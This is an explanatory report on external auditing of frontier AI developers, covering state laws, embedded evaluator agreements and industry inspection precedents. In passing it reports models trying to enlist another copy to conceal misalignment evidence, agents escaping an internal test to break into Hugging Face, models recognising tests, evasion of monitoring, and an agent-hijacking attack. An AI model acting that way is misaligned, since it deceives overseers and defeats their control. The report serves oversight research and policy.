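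A signatory that hired an undemanding auditor, or none, would not break any law. It might face a consumer-protection case if it advertised an audit that never took place, but nobody can use the Accord to make it open its files. The access agreements that companies signed after the Accord are private contracts, covered in the next section.

Trump also said he would name someone to oversee the Accord. Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026) reports that on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". It is uncertain whether Clayton's office will examine the audits.

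The federal government has a separate voluntary framework for reviewing frontier AI systems, which supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. Its contents were still secret in September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish it. The letter describes a confidential process that gives the government priority access. Such a review doesn't give outside auditors access, and outsiders can't judge its standards while the framework is secret. Federal purchasing rules, covered in a later section, address political slant only in models the government buys.

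Congress could replace the state laws with a national one. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have circulated a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which opens with a title on frontier AI governance. As of early October 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed this or any other law overriding the state laws.

A company can comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the Illinois Act, but only if the state finds that the federal document requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to its own. The Accord could hardly qualify, because it doesn't legally require anything. If a federal agency did issue suitable guidance, Illinois could penalise a company that chose to follow it and then broke it, even if the guidance carried no federal penalty. An act of Congress that overrode state law would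 be a bigger threat to the Illinois audit requirement, because it could abolish the requirement without replacing it.

### Would an auditor see alignment data or model internals?

| Measure | Who must have an audit | Who may audit | Standard | What the auditor may see | Who gets the report | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year | A competent third party chosen by the company; no licence or register | Section 10 of the Act and the company's own framework | "Reasonably necessary" materials | The company in full; the state and public with redactions | 1 January 2028 |
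| California SB 813 | Nobody | Organizations the state approves for expertise | Criteria not yet written | Whatever a contract allows | No duty to report findings to the state | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Registered auditors; no test of competence | Industry standards, where suitable ones exist | Whatever a contract allows | The audited company | 1 January 2029 |
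| California SB 53 and AB 2013 | Nobody | No auditor | Disclosure only | Public documents | No audit report | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | No auditor | Disclosure only | Public documents | No audit report | 1 January 2027 |
| White House Accord | Six signatories, voluntarily | An external auditor; no legal test of competence | None in law | No legal right | No legal duty to publish | Signed 29 September 2026 |

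None of these measures explicitly gives an auditor a right to alignment data or model internals. The Illinois Act is the only one under which an auditor could argue for that right. Suppose a company's framework promises that it trains its models to refuse requests for help with nerve agents. The auditor has to check whether the company kept that promise, and could reasonably claim to need the refusal examples used in training. The company could reply that tests of the finished model are enough, as Cen and colleagues argue for audits in general. The Act doesn't name anyone to settle the dispute, although the Attorney General might claim in court that an audit without the necessary materials doesn't satisfy the Act.

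The argument is weaker for model internals. The Act refers to "materials" and allows restrictions on note-taking, copying and removal, which suggests that lawmakers had documents in mind. Fine-tuning a model or reading its activations requires access to a running system. The Act doesn't mention testing the model, so an auditor could conceivably complete the audit by reading files and interviewing staff.

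Even an auditor who won the argument over nerve agents might learn nothing about the massacre in our earlier example, because the company could hand over only the examples that concern weapons. If it handed over the whole refusal dataset and the auditor found the massacre there, the finding would fall outside the audit's scope, and the confidentiality terms would probably stop the auditor from telling anyone.

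## How much have AI companies let outside evaluators see?

Until recently, AI companies mostly let outside evaluators send prompts to a model shortly before its release. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began bringing small teams into their offices, and some of these teams can now read training data and code. The companies still choose the evaluators and what those evaluators study. So far the evaluators have mostly looked for models that work against their developers, not for objectionable rules that the developers wrote.

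### Tests before release

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4 in 2023. It says each team uses its own methods to reach a claim about a particular ability. The teams that tested GPT-5 looked at whether it could work alone on long tasks, plan laboratory experiments, attack computer systems or deceive its overseers. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers of o3, an earlier model, received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates.

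An auditor who suspects a rule like the one about the massacre could test an early checkpoint to see whether the model used to answer the question. This would only work if the company saved the checkpoint before the refusal training. A checkpoint from a few weeks before launch would probably come after it.

Evaluators have also had little time to test models before release. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release and did not assess the model's alignment. Other evaluators have had less than a week with a model, or no access until it was public.

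The June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much access a company can give outside evaluators without letting them on site. METR could query the finished model and a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, and could read the model's raw written reasoning (METR, 2026). OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about its key safety claims and told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model had tried to enlist another copy of itself in concealing evidence of misalignment.

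METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such incidents, but it had only OpenAI's account of them. It also warned that a later model with fewer visible faults might simply have learned to evade the company's monitoring. METR thinks evaluators can't rule that out with tests before release, because they would need deep access to internal systems.

METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. Both sides informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR reports that the review changed none of METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR therefore cautions that its evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight".

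Government institutes have worked on similar terms. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker. CAISI combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI agent, and took control of the agent's session in about half of its attempts. This security testing was valuable, but a government learns nothing from such flaws about what the model has been trained to withhold.

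Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in early summer 2025. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how each company ran its in-house tests on the other's models, looking for problems such as flattering the user, resisting shutdown and helping with misuse. The companies published their findings in parallel. The models were already public, so neither company had to show its rival unreleased work. But the companies switched off some of the safeguards that sit outside the model, which an ordinary black-box tester cannot do.

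By September 2026, Apollo Research thought this style of testing was inadequate. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. For example, a misaligned model might try to corrupt the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and models may recognise tests. Apollo was by then working to become an embedded evaluator (an outsider who works inside a company with some of its employees' access), so it had an interest in this conclusion. But METR had said much the same about GPT-5.6 Sol, for which it had just published an evaluation of the older kind.

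### Three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier AI company in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about. This is some of the best evidence that an outside evaluator working within a company can find something useful, although it comes from only one person testing one system.

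The second assessment followed an accident in July, when OpenAI agents escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate the agents' behaviour. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

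Charnock and colleagues note that the team could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The team also had far more material than its three members could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

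The team published these limitations along with its findings on how the agents had behaved and worked together. Letting the investigators query the model would have solved only part of their problem, because they would still have had too many records to read in six days. An auditor who receives a company's whole alignment dataset would have the same difficulty unless the contract also provides enough time and people.

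### What is employee-like access?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access too. Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, which is weaker than a commitment.

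The phrase "employee-like access" is imprecise because employees have different levels of access. An engineer who trains models can open files that a salesperson can't. Charnock and colleagues define it more usefully as the same access given to employees who do similar risk assessments, or to senior alignment researchers. Evaluators would also receive anything else they ask for unless the company has a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to tell them.

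Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's plan would let embedded evaluators observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models. The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business Faculty would lead the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work, and the two companies already had a business partnership. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial ties to the companies they assess.

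### Anthropic's agreement with METR

In the second week of October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would leak trade secrets. A person familiar with the negotiations said Anthropic had since become more open. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

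Anthropic announced its terms the next day. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

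The agreement belongs to a scheme with three tiers that Anthropic is still developing.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve it |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can challenge redactions publicly |
| Third | Employee-like | Similar to the second tier |

METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the first, where it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. For now, SecureBio has a weaker right to publish than METR does, so a statement that Anthropic "has embedded evaluators" is incomplete unless it gives their tier.

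Of the three exclusions, the one for model architecture usually matters least to an audit of alignment policy, because an auditor can understand a list of refused topics without knowing how the network is designed. The exclusion of customer data matters more, since real conversations would show how often a rule affects people. The exclusion for legally privileged information could be the most serious. If a government asked a company to adopt its official account of a massacre, and the company's lawyers advised on the request, the company might have a legitimate reason to withhold the documents that explain where the resulting rule came from.

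Reuters does not list alignment data among the exclusions, so METR might be able to read refusal examples, but only if Anthropic's risk assessment teams can.

METR's right to challenge redactions in public matters because a company that blacked out an embarrassing paragraph would risk a public complaint. But if METR calls a redaction unjustified and Anthropic insists that it protects a trade secret, readers can't tell who is right, and the announced terms don't seem to give anyone else the job of deciding. The terms are also Anthropic's own description of the deal. METR did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment.

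### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

A month later OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In the announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promises "deep access" to internal models and systems and says the work supports its commitments under the White House Accord. Depending on the evaluation, the assessors may receive checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and may talk to researchers.

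Apollo has the most detailed published terms. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and study "subversion", a model secretly undermining its developer's efforts to align and control it. They will assess four claims. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published on 1 October, had already set out Apollo's own version of these as claims that any developer must be able to make with confidence to continue safely. The last column of the table gives the promised evidence that seems most relevant to each claim.

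| Claim in the OpenAI pilot | Apollo's version of 1 October | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | The same in substance | Training data; records of training runs with the rewards the model received |
| Strong tests and attacks do not elicit subversion | Strong tests suggest that the model has no propensity for subversion | Selected models and checkpoints, with tools and computing power for Apollo's own tests |
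| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | The same in substance | Monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged |
| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Subversive reasoning would be detected | The model's written reasoning during training |

Two of the claims are a little weaker in the pilot. A finding that tests didn't elicit subversion is about the tests, whereas Apollo's earlier wording was a conclusion about the model. Reasoning can also be detectable without anyone detecting it, such as when the company's monitors don't cover the system where it appears. This may only be phrasing, because OpenAI also says that Apollo will assess whether its safeguards would catch the behaviour. Apollo's reports should make clear which version it tested.

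The access OpenAI plans to give six embedded Apollo researchers is impressive by earlier standards. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch story, lists relevant code and datasets, the results of reinforcement learning runs with the available reasoning and rewards, and the ability to query intermediate checkpoints. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's own list for the first stage, which also includes records of interventions in training. An evaluator could use these records to see what OpenAI did when training went wrong.

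In an earlier proposal for assessing whole training runs, Apollo Research listed the material it wanted: intermediate checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, the training environments, the reward signals, the datasets used for fine-tuning and the developer's response to warning signs. The pilot seems to include much of this list, at least for the models and periods the two sides have agreed on.

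OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps this promise, since an unfavourable dataset may also be a trade secret.

Apollo may speak only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest names. If another employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. This would make it hard for an employee to report a problem to Apollo in confidence.

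Apollo will publish two reports, one on the incentives that training creates and the other on testing, internal use and detection. Each will describe Apollo's methods and the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding makes the company look bad. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how well readers can judge those conclusions.

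The rule for employees' remarks is stricter. Apollo can publish information from a conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an authorised engineer told Apollo that her team stopped running a test after a model failed it, Apollo could look for the change in the test records and publish what it found. Without such records, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm her account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but could not publish her account.

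This rule is reasonable in that employees can be mistaken and informal remarks are poor evidence. But a company can also use it to keep out information it never wrote down. In the massacre example, a manager may have passed on a government's request in a meeting. An auditor who learned of the meeting from an attendee would need either a document that may not exist or confirmation from the company that agreed to the request.

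### The other three assessors

METR's main task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints, training and testing transcripts, and monitoring records from that run. METR can set its own priorities within the "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements", according to OpenAI's text as quoted by Mowshowitz. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

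In an October proposal for assessing alignment, METR wrote that outside experimenters would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote, quoted by Mother Jones, that its assessment will be "less expansive" than the proposal. METR's terms are therefore narrower at OpenAI than at Anthropic, which suggests that the difference comes from the companies, not from what METR is willing to do.

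Transluce, a nonprofit research group, will look for gaps in the tests that OpenAI uses to check alignment after post-training. Transluce will have access only to the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance.

Goodfire sells interpretability tools, and its researchers will use them on the internals of OpenAI's models to monitor training runs and find the causes of unwanted behaviour. This is the deepest white-box work in the group. Its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. A company that helps with training is badly placed to audit it, though Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer.

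The table compares four arrangements from 2026, starting with the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

| | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, October | Apollo at OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Remote testing | Three people, six days on site | Six people; Amodei has pledged an ongoing arrangement | Six people, four months |
| Models | Finished model and a version without safeguards | No queries to the model involved | Roughly what internal risk teams have, but not the architecture | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints |
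| Data and code | OpenAI's reports of internal incidents | No direct access to infrastructure data | Roughly what internal risk teams have, but no customer data | Relevant code, datasets and training records |
| Staff | Written answers to a questionnaire | An OpenAI researcher as technical contact | Anthropic promises evaluators can speak with staff | Authorised employees only |
| Publication | OpenAI had to approve the post | Findings published in August | No veto; METR can question redactions | Two reports; OpenAI can redact evidence and must attest to unsupported staff remarks |

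### The dispute over OpenAI's promise

Critics compared the November agreements with what Altman had said in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She added that "nobody has access to internal Slack", the messaging service where employees discuss their work. She thinks interviews matter because employees tell an outsider what the outsider is missing.

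An auditor who saw a casual remark about "the history rule" in a chat channel would have the kind of suspicion that the agents in AuditBench struggled to form.

Mother Jones notes that OpenAI often approves each member of an assessor's team. It argues that in a truly independent investigation, the company would not have the final say on much of what the assessors investigate, or set different terms for each assessor. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright violations.

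OpenAI says there are no agreed standards yet for embedded evaluations. Its spokesperson Gaby Raila said the company expects to deepen its relationships with outside assessors over time. OpenAI also said assessors can ask to speak with employees who aren't on the approved list and can get official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, said the access covers "some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

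An outsider who can read the rewards from an unreleased model's training run sees far more than METR did in June, and OpenAI had no legal duty to allow it. But the terms don't match what Altman promised, because an employee doesn't need the company's permission to talk to a colleague. Mowshowitz similarly welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors, but notes that OpenAI tied the agreements to the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He suspects that the company is retreating from that stronger commitment and hopes he is wrong.

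Three safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed later said they were worried that the company was walking back its promise on embedded evaluations. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face incident. He called Altman's phrase "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He also argued that auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job".

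Korbak had inside knowledge of the earlier investigation, so his opinion of the access deserves some weight, though as a dismissed employee he may also have a grievance. Boise State Public Radio does not report why OpenAI dismissed the three, and the timing alone doesn't show that their views on evaluators played a part. Whatever the reason, the dismissals could affect the assessments. Employees considering telling an assessor about a problem now know that three safety colleagues have lost their jobs and that OpenAI will join the conversation if they aren't on the approved list.

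### How the terms compare with Apollo's principles

Apollo Research set out its own position in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) on 30 September, before it signed with OpenAI. Apollo proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report the result publicly. It warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack the access or resources they need, or if their findings have little influence on decisions about developing AI. Apollo calls the principles a minimal starting point.

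The pilot follows this design closely. Apollo will publish a verdict on four claims, along with its methods and limitations. This is better than an open-ended review because readers will know what Apollo set out to test and which claims it could not settle. The drawback is that the pilot does not cover anything outside those claims.

The access to data comes close to what Apollo wanted, but the staff rules fall short of the employee-equivalent access that Apollo had called necessary the day before it published the principles. Apollo has described the pilot as an ambitious first step towards broader rights. Six people for four months is a large improvement on three people for six days, and OpenAI will supply tools and computing power. Whether these resources are enough depends on how many training runs and models the agreement covers.

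The weakest part is the findings' influence on decisions. The terms that Apollo and OpenAI have described cover access and publication but don't seem to oblige OpenAI to delay a training run or a release if one of the claims fails. Charnock and colleagues would go further by making a senior employee accountable for the company's response and sending serious or unresolved concerns to an oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company would then publish which recommendations it intends to adopt.

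They also recommend that assessments run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every three months. The evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction materially affects the conclusions. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to this model. Apollo's falls short mainly because it ends after four months, and a company that knows when the assessors will leave can wait until then to change a policy.

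Evaluators may struggle to get stricter terms while the companies choose who evaluates them. NPR describes a "lopsided power dynamic" in which evaluators have no uniform rules. Common minimum terms would help, and the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has published some. The forum's chair works for Transluce, which has accepted pre-approved access at OpenAI.

### Could any of these evaluators find a censorship rule?

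Like Brundage and colleagues' plan, these assessments look for behaviour that the developer did not intend, so they could miss harmful behaviour that it did intend. A model trained on a rule to hide a massacre could satisfy all four of Apollo's claims, and a report that found no problems would still be accurate. METR's search for misaligned behaviour at OpenAI would probably miss the rule too.

Transluce seems to have the best chance of finding an undisclosed rule at OpenAI. It is looking for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and it could reasonably ask whether any of those tests check for political slant or for refusals that aren't in the published Model Spec. At Anthropic, METR could report such a rule if it found one, because the company has given up its veto over findings about its practices. But METR's expertise is in dangerous capabilities and loss of control, so it has little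 reason to look for one.

Charnock and colleagues expect embedded assessments to expand into other areas and to turn up problems nobody had thought to ask about. Auditing alignment policy would be a fairly small extension, because the companies have already given outsiders some access to what an auditor would need: training data, checkpoints and the people who work on them. The contract would have to add a fifth claim to Apollo's list, for example that the company has published or shown the auditor every rule about what to withhold that it trains its models to follow.

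## What happened when other industries opened their systems to inspectors?

Inspectors in other industries have found serious faults once they could look inside, though often not the faults they expected. Inspection has failed when a company showed inspectors something different from what its customers got, or when inspectors lacked the power or the incentive to act on what they saw.

The closest precedent for an AI audit is a British centre that opened in 2010 to inspect the products and source code of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment.

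### Huawei's source code

BT, which runs much of the UK's telecoms network, signed a contract for Huawei equipment in 2005. According to *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), the Intelligence and Security Committee's report to Parliament, British intelligence had warned that the Chinese state might exploit weaknesses in the equipment to intercept or disrupt traffic. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Oxfordshire. Its staff examined Huawei's products and their source code, the human-readable form of a program, for flaws that an attacker could use.

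Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff. They were UK nationals with security clearance, and their director had been a deputy director of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. He alone controlled the centre's budget. The Intelligence and Security Committee still called this a "self-policing arrangement" and wanted GCHQ to employ the staff. It also found that Huawei began to release the code needed for a full assessment only in March 2012, more than a year after the centre opened. Using the centre was voluntary, and two of the five operators with Huawei equipment didn't use it.

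The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), a review by the national security adviser, recommended that the centre's staff stay on Huawei's payroll. As employees, they had complete access to the company's products, code and engineers. Huawei's confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers would have complicated access for anyone else. In exchange, GCHQ would lead the appointment of senior staff. A new Oversight Board, chaired by a GCHQ official with a Huawei executive as deputy, would check the centre's work and independence.

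This argument closely resembles the one about employee-like access at AI companies. Unlike METR's evaluators at Anthropic, HCSEC's staff were actual employees of the company they inspected. The arrangement seems to have worked better than the committee feared, since the Oversight Board later published very harsh findings about that company, which funded the inspections.

Huawei still had some influence over the inspections. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* describes the yearly audit in which the accountancy firm Ernst & Young checked the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters. In 2020 Huawei was late delivering six of the nine pieces of hardware that the inspectors requested. A contractual matter also limited which products the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ responsible for this work, could choose for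 inspection. The board accepted that the late deliveries had done no harm, but insisted that no contract should restrict the NCSC's choice.

The government set up the centre because it feared sabotage, but the inspectors mostly found careless engineering. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2019), the centre had 38 staff in 2018, evaluated 39 products that year and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators. Many were basic mistakes, such as default passwords and unprotected memory. The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

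That doesn't rule out sabotage. GCHQ had told the Intelligence and Security Committee that nobody could check more than a million lines of code and be sure of finding everything. Bad engineering also makes deliberate flaws harder to recognise, because a planted mistake can look like an accidental one.

### Was it the same code?

Inspectors read source code, but telecoms equipment runs binaries, the machine-readable files compiled from it. A company could show inspectors clean source code and ship a binary made from something else. To rule this out, HCSEC planned to build each product from the source code it inspected and compare the result with the binary that Huawei supplied to operators. The two didn't have to be identical, but the inspectors had to be able to explain any differences, a standard the board calls "binary equivalence".

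HCSEC couldn't do this at any useful scale because Huawei's software builds were disorderly. Huawei's build computers still held leftovers from earlier builds. Some of its tools were long out of date and could turn the same source into different binaries. Components with the same version number sometimes contained significantly different code. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2019 that Huawei had managed a repeatable build of one product, a piece of broadband equipment, but that no UK operator could install that version. More than eight years after the centre opened, its inspectors still couldn't be confident that the code they had read was the code running in British networks.

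The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) concluded that the centre had met its obligation to provide assurance that the risks were "sufficiently mitigated". By 2019 the board would offer only "limited assurance". Huawei's engineering had probably not become much worse in two years, but the centre's inspectors had tried to reproduce its products and discovered how little they could verify.

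By the next report (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2020), HCSEC had confirmed a match for eight builds. But Huawei had produced these through a special project rather than its normal process, so the NCSC doubted that it could keep doing so. Four British operators were also using five versions of the same 5G base station, which added to the work because HCSEC had to analyse each one. And a match confirms only that the inspectors read the right code. It does not show whether the code is good, as the board had pointed out in 2019.

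Getting Huawei to change was harder than finding the faults. GCHQ had first demanded proper management of its builds in 2010. HCSEC described many of the remaining problems in a 2016 report, which Huawei rejected, and two years later the inspectors found the same problems across its product lines. Huawei did better when the NCSC demanded a specific repair. In 2019 HCSEC found critical flaws in equipment that connects customers to the network, and the NCSC required the company to rewrite the faulty code. By the end of 2020 Huawei had fixed every vulnerability HCSEC had reported, but the HCSEC Oversight Board saw no overall improvement in its engineering quality that year.

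The inspections mattered less to Huawei's future in Britain than American trade sanctions did. In 2020 the United States tightened restrictions on the company's suppliers, so Huawei would have to redesign its products with different components. The NCSC advised operators to stop buying some products because it no longer expected to be able to provide enough assurance about them. The UK Government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) announced a legal requirement for operators to remove Huawei's technology from public 5G networks by the end of 2027. In effect, the government had made use of the equipment depend on whether it could be inspected. Public reporting on the inspections was also disrupted. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* cites a Telegraph story that a minister shelved the report due after the 2021 one.

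AI auditors are likely to meet the same problem. An auditor could read a company's alignment policy and all of its refusal data without knowing whether the model that customers use was trained using them. HCSEC could at least try to rebuild a product, but retraining a frontier model would cost far too much, and the result would differ from the original anyway. The company's own records would therefore have to show which data went into which version of the model. A company that kept such records as badly as Huawei could fail an audit without hiding anything. Checking that the weights an auditor inspected are the ones in use is an easier problem, which a later section covers.

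An alignment policy is easier to read than a million lines of source code because it is written in ordinary language. Anyone who finds the page can understand a rule telling annotators to prefer the official death toll, as in the massacre example. But an auditor learns less about the product from reading the rule, because a written rule only influences what a model learns, whereas source code largely determines what a binary does.

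### Volkswagen's test mode

Regulators in the United States certified cars mainly by measuring their emissions, and did not read the engine software. Manufacturers needed a certificate for each model year, which required a car's emissions to stay below a limit while it ran on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a stationary car turn its wheels.

The US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Pleads Guilty* describes how Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised whether a car was being tested on a dynamometer or driven on the road. The software turned on full emissions controls only during the test, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these diesel vehicles in the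 United States.

The regulators also relied on disclosure. Manufacturers had to list in their applications any device that could make the emissions controls less effective, and Volkswagen left its software off the list. The company's written description agreed with the test results, but this was no evidence that the cars complied, because Volkswagen controlled the description and its software could detect the test.

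The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, and researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy together, though neither group was looking for fraud at Volkswagen. The researchers measured emissions from diesel cars with portable equipment on ordinary roads. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* reports that the groups hypothesized that European emissions tests were weaker than American ones. They seem to have expected cars sold in America to be clean on the road as well, but found that the Volkswagens weren't.

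The researchers could show that something was wrong but not why. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* describes how their results led the EPA and the California regulator to investigate further. According to the EPA's formal notice to Volkswagen, the agencies refused to certify the company's 2016 diesel cars until it explained the results. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted what it had done. The software had been in its cars since the 2009 model year.

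People inside the company had known much earlier. According to the government's account, reproduced on the trade site DieselNet, some of the cars began to suffer hardware failures around 2012. Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the cars were running in "dyno mode" on the road, which put more stress on the exhaust system. An outsider with access to the fault reports and the right to question those engineers might have uncovered the software years earlier. Such an investigation would still have faced resistance, since the company admitted obstructing justice by destroying documents, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty*.

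Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties and to accept an independent monitor, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports that the EPA told all manufacturers it was adding tests to find defeat devices.

The Volkswagen case complicates the crash-test argument in *Auditing AI*. Official tests that didn't examine the software missed the cheating, but the researchers who caught it never saw the software either. They measured the same emissions under conditions that the software did not treat as a test. An auditor could do the same with a chatbot by asking the same questions through an ordinary customer's account and through the official audit account, then comparing the answers.

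This comparison would be weaker for AI. Anyone can buy a car and drive it, but outsiders can't use models that a company runs only internally. Volkswagen's software also had to distinguish only two fairly simple situations, whereas some AI models recognise tests from subtle features of a conversation, even when nobody has trained them to.

### Facebook's data for researchers

Facebook gave outsiders data about its platform instead of access to the platform itself. In 2018 it agreed to share data with academics through Social Science One, an organisation that two American professors set up to study the effect of social media on democracy. The academics would choose the research projects, and Facebook would supply the data. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) uses the project as an example of a company promising access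 and then repeatedly delaying it. Facebook said it needed time to protect users' privacy, which was a real difficulty soon after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained data on millions of users. Researchers got the main dataset in early 2020, almost two years after the announcement.

In September 2021 the Washington Post reported that the dataset left out about half of Facebook's American users, mainly people who had shown too little interest in politics for the company to classify their views. Facebook called this an accident. Researchers had already used the data in published work on political behaviour, where leaving out the least political users matters a great deal. An Italian academic found the error when he compared the private data with figures in a report that Facebook had just published, and without that report the researchers might never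 have known.

Before the 2020 US election, Facebook let academics run experiments on how its news feed affected political polarisation. Godinot and colleagues note that the feed's algorithm changed during the project without notice. The academics were comparing users who saw the normal feed with users who saw an altered one, so a change to the normal feed affected what their results meant. An AI auditor who spends four months testing a model could have the same problem if the company changes the system prompt halfway through.

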